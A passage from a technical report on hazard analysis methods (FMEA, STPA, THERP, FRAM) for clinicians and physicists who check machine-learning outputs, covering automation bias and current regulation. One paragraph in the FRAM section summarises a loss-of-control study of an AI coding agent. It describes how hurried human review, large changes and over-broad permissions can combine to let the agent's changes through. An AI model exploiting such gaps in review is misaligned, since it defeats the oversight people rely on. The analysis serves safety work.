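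Incident reports cannot supply error rates, because nobody records how many times people used each device without trouble. More than 98% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied concerned fewer than five devices, and they point out that the manufacturers of those devices may be more diligent about reporting. Few reports describe errors that someone caught before they caused harm. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and only 4% near misses. Clinicians have no particular reason to tell the FDA about a short outline they spotted and extended, and they may never learn of one they missed.

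The reports are more useful for finding rows for the FMEA, and the team can plant the errors they describe in its next test. Babic and colleagues mention a related study in which user errors and the way people applied AI devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm, so the narratives are worth reading closely even when the coded fields are blank.

Treatment records are a better source for rates. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied patients receiving radiotherapy for bladder cancer and found that the accuracy of the physician-supervised outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's initial outlines. These were the model's own errors, occurring at their natural frequency in the treatment of real patients. A clinic could collect similar evidence by having a second clinician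 redraw one in every fifty approved outlines without seeing the model's draft, then counting how many of those approved outlines had stopped short.

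## Other hazard analyses for human interaction with model outputs

The physicists who missed the deleted slices in the Radiation Planning Assistant later said they had thought the step was paperwork. The FMEA row for that error had three scores but no field for what a physicist thinks the step is for. Other methods cover this kind of information. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers what people believe about a system and where those beliefs come from. Human reliability analysis, which comes from the nuclear industry, quantifies how much one error makes the next more likely. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine.

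### Control loops and unsafe actions

In STPA, the analyst works down from the losses the system must avoid. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases the method on the view that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. STPA therefore suits a model that writes outlines, which can produce a poor outline without malfunctioning.

The analyst starts with a loss, such as a tumour that grows back, and a hazard that could lead to it, such as a treatment plan based on a short outline. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) builds this diagram from a basic loop, in which a controller sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller can be a person or a computer, and chooses actions according to its "process model", which for a person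 means their beliefs about the process.

If a cancer specialist corrects the outlines and a physicist then approves them for planning, much as in the Radiation Planning Assistant, the control structure would include loops for both steps.

| Controller | What they control | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic managers | Staff | Set procedures and the time per patient | Waiting times, incident reports |
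| Specialist | Outlines | Corrects them and passes them on | Scan and the model's outlines |
| Physicist | Planning software | Approves the outlines | Scan, outlines and a report of edits |

The analyst then works out when each control action would be unsafe, using four standard possibilities.

| Possibility | Unsafe version of "approve the outlines" |
|---|---|
| Action not taken | Physicist withholds approval from sound outlines, so treatment starts late |
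| Action taken | Physicist approves the outlines when the tumour outline stops short |
| Wrong time or order | Physicist approves before the specialist has finished correcting |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not fit a single click, but the specialist might stop correcting after one edge |

Each entry includes the circumstances as well as the action, since approving an outline is safe if the outline is good but unsafe if it is short. The team can therefore analyse an approval without first deciding whether it counts as a use error.

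### Why the approval seemed reasonable

STPA originally included little guidance on human behaviour. *Engineering for humans*, France's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the method to help analysts understand why an unsafe action may have looked appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, demonstrated the extension on the pilots' handling of the stall that led to the loss of Air France flight 447.

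In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, an earlier presentation with General Motors, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) work through the steps for a car that parks itself. They start with a driver who does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. They list beliefs the driver could be wrong about, covering the system's state (such as whether it is on), its behaviour (whether it is reacting properly) and the surroundings (whether anything is in the way). They then look for an explanation for each wrong belief. For example, the system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change and misunderstood it.

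The last step covers drivers who understand the situation correctly but still don't brake. A clearer obstacle display would not help them. They may not know that the brake works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may be waiting for the system to act.

Here are the same steps for a physicist who approves a short outline.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | Physicist approves the outlines when the tumour outline stops a centimetre short |
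| Wrong belief | "A specialist has already checked this outline" |
| How the belief arose | The workflow puts the specialist's review first, and the screen looks the same whether or not it took place |
| Why someone with doubts might still approve | Outlines seem to be the physicians' business, and approving is the quickest way to get the patient treated |
| Possible changes | Software shows who reviewed each outline and blocks approval if nobody did; a "send back" button sits beside "approve" |

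The belief in the second row is reasonable. Nealon and colleagues themselves expected physicians to have reviewed the outlines before anyone uploaded them, and therefore thought that errors at the physicists' step would mostly come from data transfer. The software's report also flags outlines that someone has edited, so a short outline that nobody touched produces no warning, and the physicist can't tell whether a specialist examined and agreed with it or never opened it.

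Green and colleagues also consider a driver who realises that they don't know whether a pedestrian is in the way, which may prompt them to look. In the clinic, a display can make the physicist similarly aware of what they don't know. The software cannot show that an outline is wrong, but it can show that no specialist has reviewed it. Blocking approval until a specialist signs is stronger, although a signature doesn't prove that the specialist checked the outline. The specialist may also be relying on the physicist to catch mistakes later, so the analyst has to examine the two loops together.

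This table is easy to fill in now that the physicists have explained themselves, but a team might not have thought of their belief beforehand, because the method depends on knowing the users. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, applied France's questions to lorry drivers who ignore diversions and head for a closed container terminal. They identified 92 unsafe control actions and over 400 scenarios that might explain them, then designed 29 measures to cover all the scenarios. But they interviewed two people from port management, in three two-hour sessions, so the beliefs they attributed to drivers were largely the analysts' and managers' ideas. In a clinic, a team could spend an afternoon asking a few physicists what they think has happened to an outline before it reaches them.

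Phillips and colleagues also found that answering one of France's questions often answered the others, since what people believe affects which action they choose. They object more generally to modelling a person as a controller with an internal algorithm. Using their own prompts, which start from what the person is trying to achieve, they identified a scenario in which some drivers go to the terminal to see whether it is open. This scenario is useful, but France's prompts already include one about goals, so a careful analyst could probably have found it with either set of prompts.

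### STPA for drivers and modes

*Engineering for humans* compares four versions of the parking system, each more automated than the last. Green and colleagues report how many unsafe control actions they found.

| What the car does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
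| Also watches for obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The driver can make about as many kinds of error in the most automated car as in the least. These counts don't measure likelihood, so the most automated car could still be the safest. But they suggest that a manufacturer can't shorten the analysis of the driver just because the car does more of the driving.

The extension is useful for mode confusion because the analyst has to explain how a false belief about the system's state could arise. A state-machine search can list mismatches between the belief and the actual state, but not the reasons nobody noticed the change. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a gear lever that springs back to the same position after every shift, so drivers cannot see or feel which gear they have chosen. The US road safety regulator found that the lever's poor feedback made unintended gear selection more likely. A driver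 could get out wrongly believing that the car was in park. Thomas notes that the Audi A8 had a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out, so the false belief did less harm.

*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) objects that the extension places the human at the top of the control structure, supervising everything below. That is a fair description of the operator with a list of alarms, but it fits less well when driver and car share control of the steering, because each is then responding to the other. An analyst could draw them side by side, with feedback in both directions.

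STPA doesn't estimate how likely each unsafe action is. A team that has identified 92 unsafe actions will still want to know which are common, and for actions based on a model's outputs, the frequency depends on how strongly the user's mistakes correlate with the model's.

### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Engineers who assess nuclear plants can estimate this kind of dependence between people with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). When a colleague checks an operator's work, multiplying their separate error rates usually gives much too low an estimate of the chance that both err. THERP corrects for this with five levels of dependence. Its handbook, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, appeared as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983.

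The analyst estimates a basic error probability p, the probability that the second person would make an error if the task stood alone. The analyst then uses p and the level of dependence to find the probability that this person makes an error after the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas.

| Dependence | Probability of a second error after a first | With p = 0.2 |
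|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.20 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.31 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.60 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |

Each formula adds to p a fixed fraction of the difference between p and 1. The fraction is one-twentieth for low dependence, one-seventh for moderate and one-half for high. If p is 0.2, the difference is 0.8, so low dependence adds 0.04 and gives 0.24.

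The formulas describe dependence between human actions, and the handbook does not cover applying them to a person and a model. If a team does apply them this way, p is the share of short tumour outlines that a clinician would approve without any influence from the model. With p at 20%, the clinician would approve 24 of every 100 short outlines under low dependence and 60 under high dependence, so the choice of level matters far more than a small error in p.

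The NRC gives rules of thumb for choosing. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should take the higher. The NRC illustrates the levels with someone checking their own tax return:

- Adding up the same column in the same direction straight away has high dependence on the first attempt.
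- Adding it from bottom to top has low dependence, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8.
- Redoing the sums a day later without looking at the earlier ones has practically zero dependence.
- Rereading an ambiguous instruction has high or complete dependence even after a day, because the reader will probably interpret it the same way again.

These rules apply quite well to the clinic. A colleague who glances at the approved outline on the same screen is like someone adding the column the same way again. Drawing the ends of the tumour on a blank scan is closer to redoing the sums the next day. Even this may not help when the tumour's edge is ambiguous, particularly if the model learned from the clinic's own specialists and reproduces their habits. The NRC also mentions a tax firm that has no way to check a customer's wrong but believable record of expenses. A planner who receives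 outlines without the scan has no way to check them either.

The evidence on second checks in healthcare is mixed. A consultancy article, Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024), cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines prevents more errors than a single check. The article distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second person already has information from the first. Reviewing a model's outline is always a primed check, because the reviewer is reading the model's work.

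The values assigned to the dependence levels have a weak basis. The NRC draft called them interim values. Fractions of about a quarter, a half and three-quarters had been tried and dropped because the step from zero to low dependence was too large. Yang and Park found no documented basis for the values, which analysts have used for over forty years. Their estimates, from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, ranged from about 20% to 100% of the distance for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials with one or two double failures, so the estimates are too rough to replace the old values.

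The same calculation applies to the mammography experiments, where readers judged cancers that the software had missed. In Alberdi's study, readers without the aid missed 54% of the unmarked cancers and readers with it missed 79%. That is a rise of 25 points out of a possible 46, or 54% of the distance to 100%. In Taib's study, the median miss rate rose from 29% to 61%, or 45% of the distance. Both results are close to high dependence. Two unrandomised experiments can't establish a general value, but a team with no data of its own would do better to start from "high" than from "low".

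Those two calculations take p from the same difficult cancers, so a team that has only a general error rate for its clinicians would need to raise p first.

Teams should replace the formula with measurements as soon as they have any. The NRC itself set the formulas aside in one example, in which a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. It estimated that the technician would fail to become suspicious one time in ten if the resulting adjustments were small, and one time in a thousand if they were large. Both figures are judgements, but the same contrast applies to outlines. A clinician is far more likely to question a model's outline if it leaves out half a tumour than if it stops a centimetre short, and a single dependence level would hide this difference.

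The NRC's newer dependency model accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This seems a better starting point for machine-learning outputs than fixed fractions. A short outline changes what the clinician sees, where they look and how finished the work appears, and a designer can address each of these.

### Ordinary variation and FRAM

THERP analysts still assume a definite first error. A FRAM analyst describes the work as connected activities, called functions, and looks at how each one varies on normal days. Small variations may combine to cause an accident even though nobody did anything unusual.

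Each function has an output and up to five conditions. *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* defines them with hospital examples. The decision to discharge a patient from intensive care starts when the patient is ready (input), provided they no longer need drugs available only there (precondition). A nurse needs time for the paperwork (resource), and a national guideline limits discharge at night (control). The fifth condition is timing. The output of one function often becomes the input of the next.

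For the clinic, the function "review the outlines" might look like this.

| Aspect | Normal arrangement | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Model's outlines arrive in the morning | Scanner runs late, and they arrive at four |
| Precondition | Specialist has the earlier diagnostic scans | Another hospital has not sent them yet |
| Resource | Ten minutes and a good screen | Colleague is on leave, so there are five minutes |
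| Control | Clinic's guide to outlining | Guide is vague about the lower edge of this tumour |
| Time | Planning starts the next day | Patient's treatment date has moved forward |
| Output | Corrected outlines | Outlines with one end unchecked |

Each of these variations is harmless on its own, and staff cope with them every week. If they all happen on the same afternoon, the specialist may check only the middle of the tumour, trust the model for the ends, and pass the case to a physicist who assumes the whole tumour was reviewed. An FMEA team would put "too little time" and "missing scans" in separate rows, each with a modest score, and might never consider them together.

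"Muddling through in the intensive care unit", by the healthcare safety researcher Mark Sujan, is a FRAM analysis of intravenous infusions. It is part of the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, a project on pumps that would manage a patient's medicines autonomously. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* covers the same kind of work and concentrates on conflicts that staff have to manage, such as contradictory rules, competing goals and more work than they have capacity for. Such an analysis shows the designer of an autonomous pump what nurses now adjust for, which the pump would have to handle or leave to them. It describes existing practice, though, so it can't show how nurses would respond to an autonomous pump.

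*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* takes a similar approach to robots that help with wound care. The researchers built their FRAM model from 28 observations of treatments because designers often work from textbooks and policies, which leave out how staff adapt. A task list for an outlining model has the same weakness if the analyst writes it from the instructions for use.

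A recent application is closer to people reviewing a model's work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines an AI agent that writes and runs code inside a company. Developers give it tasks, automated checks and a human reviewer determine whether its changes go into the company's software, other staff monitor it, and a safety team sets its permissions. Several independent sources of variation affect the decision to accept a change. A hurried reviewer, an unusually large change and a slightly too broad permission could each be tolerable alone but not together. The physicist's approval is similarly exposed to several sources of variation, which is a good reason to examine it more closely than the other steps.

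FRAM takes a lot of work and produces less that others can check. Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022) examine its use in hospitals critically in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, and discuss how complex the models become and how differently people use them. Some treat a FRAM model as a description of reality to compute with, and others as an aid to reflection. Sujan and colleagues want more guidance for practitioners. Two competent analysts could produce quite different models of the same clinic, and neither model would include a probability or a pass mark. For a single product, FRAM is probably best limited to the one or two steps where a person decides whether a machine-learning model's output goes ahead.

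### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Few studies compare these methods on the same machine-learning system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares FMEA and STPA for machine learning. FMEA users look for failures and rank them by risk, while STPA users look for unsafe states and write requirements to prevent them, such as design changes, procedures, training and audits.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports a direct trial of both methods on the development of a text-to-image system. The lead author carried out three analyses with each method, covering different parts of the work, and three colleagues commented on the drafts. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours with either method. The two methods help with different decisions, since one produces a ranked list that suggests where to start and the other produces a control structure that shows where feedback is missing.

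The trial is weak evidence about which method finds more. One person led all six analyses, so whatever they learned from one method could have helped with the other. Image generation also has no equivalent of a clinician whose approval starts a course of radiation.

Counting findings would not show which method is better either. An STPA of port traffic produced over 400 scenarios and an FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant produced 290 failure modes, but both totals depend on how finely the teams divided their entries. Much of the case for STPA comes from its creators. Leveson writes that analysts can use it to find "unknown unknowns" early in development, a strong claim that needs outside testing. A fairer comparison would have separate teams apply STPA and FMEA to the same new product before a test with planted errors, then check which team had predicted the mistakes that users made.

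Radiotherapy would be a good place for this, because Pawlicki and others have used STPA on clinical radiotherapy, in work cited by Nealon and colleagues, and the Planning Assistant already has several FMEAs and test results. An FMEA team can evidently find the physicist's belief too, since Nair and colleagues have a row for staff who assume that someone else has done a check. But the table's columns would not have led them to it, whereas an STPA analyst has to write down the approver's beliefs before going further.

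### Why keep the use FMEA

A defender of FMEA can point to practical advantages that none of the other methods combines. Most manufacturers already have people who can carry out an FMEA. The team works through a task list, so anyone can see whether a task has no row in the table. Each row can lead to a named scenario in a validation study, as in the FDA's autoinjector example, and assessors know how to read the result.

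The table can also hold failures that involve both a model and a person. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) treats the model as one step in the clinical workflow. In one row, the model misses tumours on a scan and no experienced specialist reviews the images before the treatment decision.

The claim that FMEA takes little time is less well supported. According to the same work, a full analysis of a complex workflow can take a long time, as it did for the Planning Assistant. In the image-generation trial, FMEA was no quicker than STPA. An analysis that covers every task can also still miss hazards, because some causes of error aren't tasks, such as a heavy workload or the belief that someone else has checked.

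These are reasons to supplement the use FMEA rather than replace it. A team can keep it as the main record and do an STPA of the few rows where the main safeguard is a person checking a model's output. The team can then enter the beliefs and missing feedback in the cause column and the changes in the risk-control column. Where no measurements exist yet, the team can use the high dependence level as a provisional estimate. The table below lists suggested methods for each of the three errors.

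| Error | To find it | To quantify it | To test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Use FMEA for each kind of wrong output; STPA for beliefs about who has checked; FRAM for pressures that cut checks short | Miss rates on the model's own errors, with and without its output; THERP levels until those exist | Planted errors in realistic sessions, with an unaided comparison |
| Misread confidence | Use FMEA for fixed misreadings; STPA for beliefs that were right at another site or before an update | Share of users who misread the score; separately, the score's calibration at each site | Knowledge task, then decisions in a simulated session |
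| Mode confusion | State-machine search for mismatches; STPA for why the user would not notice | Simulator or logged responses to mode changes; none of the analyses gives a reliable rate in advance | Simulator session in which the system changes mode without an obvious signal |

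## What regulators and standards ask for

Neither the FDA nor ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to use FMEA or any other particular method. Both focus more on whether the manufacturer found the foreseeable errors, reduced the risks and can support its claims.

Most of the detail is in guidance, which is not binding in the US. "Should" in an FDA guidance document indicates a recommendation, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law another way. The binding requirements are in the FDA's quality system regulation, which incorporates ISO 13485, a quality management standard. The regulation requires manufacturers to treat usability as a design input, validate the design and document changes.

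The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Document | Status | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on human factors information in device submissions | Final, 29 May 2026; in use since 1 August | No |
| FDA guidance on applying human factors engineering | Final; reissued 3 August 2026 | No |
| FDA guidance on URRAs for drugs and combination products | Draft, July 2024 | No |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft, January 2025 | No |
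| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices | Final, August 2025 | No |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support software | Final, reissued 29 January 2026 | No |
| ISO/TS 24971-2, on ISO 14971 and machine learning | Approaching publication | No |
| IEC TS 62366-3, on usability of AI-enabled devices | In preparation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
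| ISO 21448, on road vehicles | Published 2022 | No |
| UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance | In force since September 2024 | Yes, in countries that apply it |

### The FDA's four decision points

The May 2026 guidance helps a manufacturer decide how much human factors information to include when it applies to sell a device. The answers to four questions put the application in one of three categories.

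| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an existing device? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does it change the interface, users, uses, places of use, training or labelling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does the URRA show critical tasks (new device), or new or affected ones (changed device)? | Go to D | Category 2 |
| D | Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing risk controls, should the FDA see validation data? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

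A Category 1 application needs only a conclusion and a short summary. A Category 2 application also needs a description of the users, the interface and known use problems, and an explanation of why the manufacturer is not sending validation data. Category 3 adds the URRA, a summary of earlier evaluations and the validation study.

Decision Point D is new. The FDA's 2022 draft of this guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, put any new device with a critical task directly into Category 3. A manufacturer can now argue that its critical tasks are safe enough that the FDA doesn't need the data.

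This may save less work than it appears to. Fiala and Maiorana told manufacturers that the category determines only what they submit, and that the same standard of testing applies to all three categories. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, warns that FDA reviewers are used to seeing human factors results and may ask for them anyway. She also thinks the FDA may look more closely at this evidence during inspections.

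### A simple screen and a hard judgement

If the outlining software is a new product, the answer at A is no. The answer at C is yes because approving an outline is a critical task. The category then depends on D.

The FDA's description of a complex interface, which Lenz quotes, covers devices that people program, monitor or maintain. It also covers systems with many steps, such as connecting parts or making selections that affect how the device operates. An infusion pump clearly fits this description. A screen with a finished outline and an "approve" button probably does not, even though deciding whether to approve the outline may be very hard. "Monitoring" could be read broadly to include watching for a model's mistakes, but the other examples suggest that the FDA was thinking of people managing equipment.

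In one of the FDA's examples, a new spring-loaded lancet, which pricks the skin for a drop of blood, has critical tasks but still falls into Category 2 because its interface is simple and resembles those of lancets already on sale, and the blade retracts by itself after one use. The maker of the outlining software could argue similarly that its screen is simple, that comparable products have been on the market for years and that a clinician reviews every outline.

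Each part of that argument is weak. A simple screen doesn't make the edge of a tumour easier to see. Incident reports rarely record that a clinician approved a wrong outline, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of safe use. Unlike the retracting blade, the clinician's review is an adequate control only if clinicians catch the errors. To show that they do, the manufacturer would need much the same test data it is asking not to submit.

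An FDA reviewer has grounds to disagree with the manufacturer. Maiorana said that the three considerations at Decision Point D are not exhaustive, and that others include the device's technology, how familiar users are with it and the clinical impact of its use. He declined to give a fixed definition of complexity, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what the word means. *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, an article by the consultancy humanfactors.ca, lists further circumstances that favour validation testing under the guidance, including novel technological features and more severe harm from use errors.

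The guidance can cover a simple screen that demands a hard judgement, but its examples of complexity do not include this case, so someone has to argue that it applies. A manufacturer whose main safeguard is a person checking outputs would be wise to plan for Category 3 or ask the FDA through its pre-submission programme.

### Updates that stop at Decision Point B

If a manufacturer answers "no" at B for a model update, the application goes into Category 1 and the manufacturer never reaches C, where it would consider whether the change affects a critical task.

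This is why the improved algorithm for detecting gastrointestinal lesions, whose screen is unchanged, falls into Category 1. In the sample text that Fiala and Maiorana presented, the manufacturer states that the change does not affect the interface, labelling or training, and that no further risk controls are necessary. If the new algorithm misses more flat lesions than the old one, the physician's critical task has changed and the manufacturer's statement omits this.

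The manufacturer should still find this problem through its own risk management. The problem can also reach the application if the instructions state how often the algorithm misses each type of lesion, because the update then changes the labelling and the answer at B becomes yes. It would be safer for manufacturers to answer the question at C for every model update, even when the flowchart does not lead to it.

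*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can now have a "predetermined change control plan" authorised in advance and then make the changes it covers without a new application each time. This is sensible for a model that needs regular retraining, but it makes the manufacturer more responsible for noticing when an update also changes the errors users make. The plan could, for instance, require a new test with planted errors whenever an update changes which tumours the model outlines badly.

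### Drafts and neighbouring FDA documents

The May 2026 guidance does not cover combination products, such as a drug sold in an injector. The closest document on risk analysis for those products is the July 2024 draft with the autoinjector rows. The FDA still marked that draft "not for implementation" in May 2026. Manufacturers can use its table as a model, but an assessor should not treat a departure from it as a breach.

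The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software has sections on the user interface, labelling and risk assessment, and an appendix on usability evaluation. The FDA also intends it to cover the device part of a combination product, so an injector with a model that suggests doses would come under both drafts.

The AI draft was probably still unfinished in early October 2026. Henry and Forton described it as a draft in February. The FDA had put the final version on its "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended in September. It planned to publish documents on that list if resources allowed, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The human factors guidance was on the same list and was published. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the new fiscal year.

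The FDA names automation bias in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance explains which software for clinicians falls outside device regulation. Under the fourth of four legal criteria, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA now discusses automation bias under this criterion, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley.

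The outlining software cannot use this exemption, because software that analyses medical images remains a device. But a product that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history might qualify, and the FDA would then not review its human factors evidence. Safety would depend heavily on the clinician's ability to review the reasoning, but clinicians who can review a recommendation will not necessarily do so, as happened when physicists skimmed the Planning Assistant's PDF.

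Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper published by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it doesn't undermine the concern, which the mammography experiments would support better.

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as conversational symptom checkers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise incorrect outputs and may be harmed by relying on them. The FDA asks whether advice to patients becomes less directive when the software adds "talk to your doctor". It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such products go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky for errors of over-reliance, because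 existing incident reports record them badly. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper sets no expectations for manufacturers. Comments are open until 19 October 2026.

### Two technical specifications

ISO/TS 24971-2 is guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It does not change ISO 14971's requirements. Voting on the final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), ended on 20 November 2025, and the document had not yet been published in June 2026.

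Its scope lists risks from data management, unwanted bias, information security, and the training and testing of the model. The list places "unwanted bias" among problems with data and models, so the term does not refer to automation bias. The introduction says that AI can influence what users do, and that even well-trained clinicians may struggle to understand how a model reached its output. Neither passage mentions over-reliance. An analyst who needs guidance on over-reliance should start with the annexes on example hazards and on devices with a level of autonomy.

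Engler's criticisms of the draft suggest that the other specification, IEC TS 62366-3, may not help much with over-reliance either. For now, an assessor who finds no mention of over-reliance in a file has a stronger case under ISO 14971 itself, which requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to verify that their risk controls work. Two decades of experiments on automation bias make it hard for a manufacturer to claim that over-reliance was unforeseeable.

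### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act as adopted in 2024 included medical devices that need a notified body's assessment in this group, so the outlining software would probably have until August 2028. Its manufacturer should check whether later changes to EU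 device law have altered this.

Naming automation bias in law is useful because a provider can no longer treat it as an academic worry. But awareness is a modest goal, which a provider might try to meet with a paragraph in the manual, and even training was not enough for Alberdi's readers. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. An assessor will need test results to judge whether oversight is effective.

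### Road vehicles

To follow ISO 21448, car makers must identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, work out what hazards it could cause, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The standard is voluntary, though a regulator or customer may require it.

UN Regulation No. 171, which is binding in the EU and other places that apply it, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is still engaged and warn the driver if not. The manufacturer must guard against foreseeable misuse and help the driver keep track of the system's mode. These duties correspond closely to the rows for over-reliance and mode confusion in a use FMEA.

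The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and the recording rules the NTSB wants were still only a recommendation in 2026. Wherever the car is sold, an assessor should ask exactly how the monitoring works, including how long a driver must glance at the road to reset a timer like BlueCruise's.

### What an assessor can check

A reviewer can look for four things in the file for a product that relies on people to check a model's outputs. In the table, "required" includes the requirements of voluntary standards, which a manufacturer must meet if it claims to follow them.

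| Look for | Required | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| A stated human role | Intended use and users (ISO 14971, IEC 62366-1); effective oversight of high-risk systems once Article 14 applies | Who checks which outputs, in how much time, and who checks afterwards |
| Rows for accepting wrong outputs | Analysis of foreseeable misuse (ISO 14971), though it does not name this error | Separate rows for misses, false alarms and outputs outside the model's scope, and a row for rejecting good outputs |
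| Evidence that a person will catch the error | Verification that each risk control works (ISO 14971) | Planted errors in realistic sessions, with an unaided comparison |
| An update when the model changes | Review, approval and records of design changes (FDA quality system regulation) | A revised URRA, a repeat of the planted-error test and a new calibration check |

The stated human role needs to be checked against the rest of the file. If the instructions require the clinician to review every slice but the manufacturer's sales material advertises approval in two minutes, at least one of them is wrong.

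The evidence cited in a file can look convincing without showing that a risk control works. Suppose the row for short outlines gives "clinician reviews outline" as the risk control, and the last column cites a validation study in which all 15 clinicians completed the review task. The assessor should find out whether any of the outlines in that study were wrong. If all of them were good, the study showed that clinicians can use the screen and click "approve", but not that they will catch a short outline. If the study did include planted errors, the assessor should check that it scored whether clinicians approved the outlines, rather than what they said in comments.

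An assessor can also trace the claim from the test back to the URRA. Fiala and Maiorana expect the URRA to cover all user tasks, critical or not, and to link them to any validation testing. An error that appeared in the study but has no row in the URRA suggests that nobody revised the analysis afterwards.

They also describe the URRA as a living document, which the manufacturer updates as it discovers new risks during design. For a machine-learning product, the updates have to continue after launch. A quick first check is to compare the model version named in the URRA with the version now on sale. If they differ, the manufacturer should be able to show a dated decision on whether the new version makes different mistakes and whether users still catch them.
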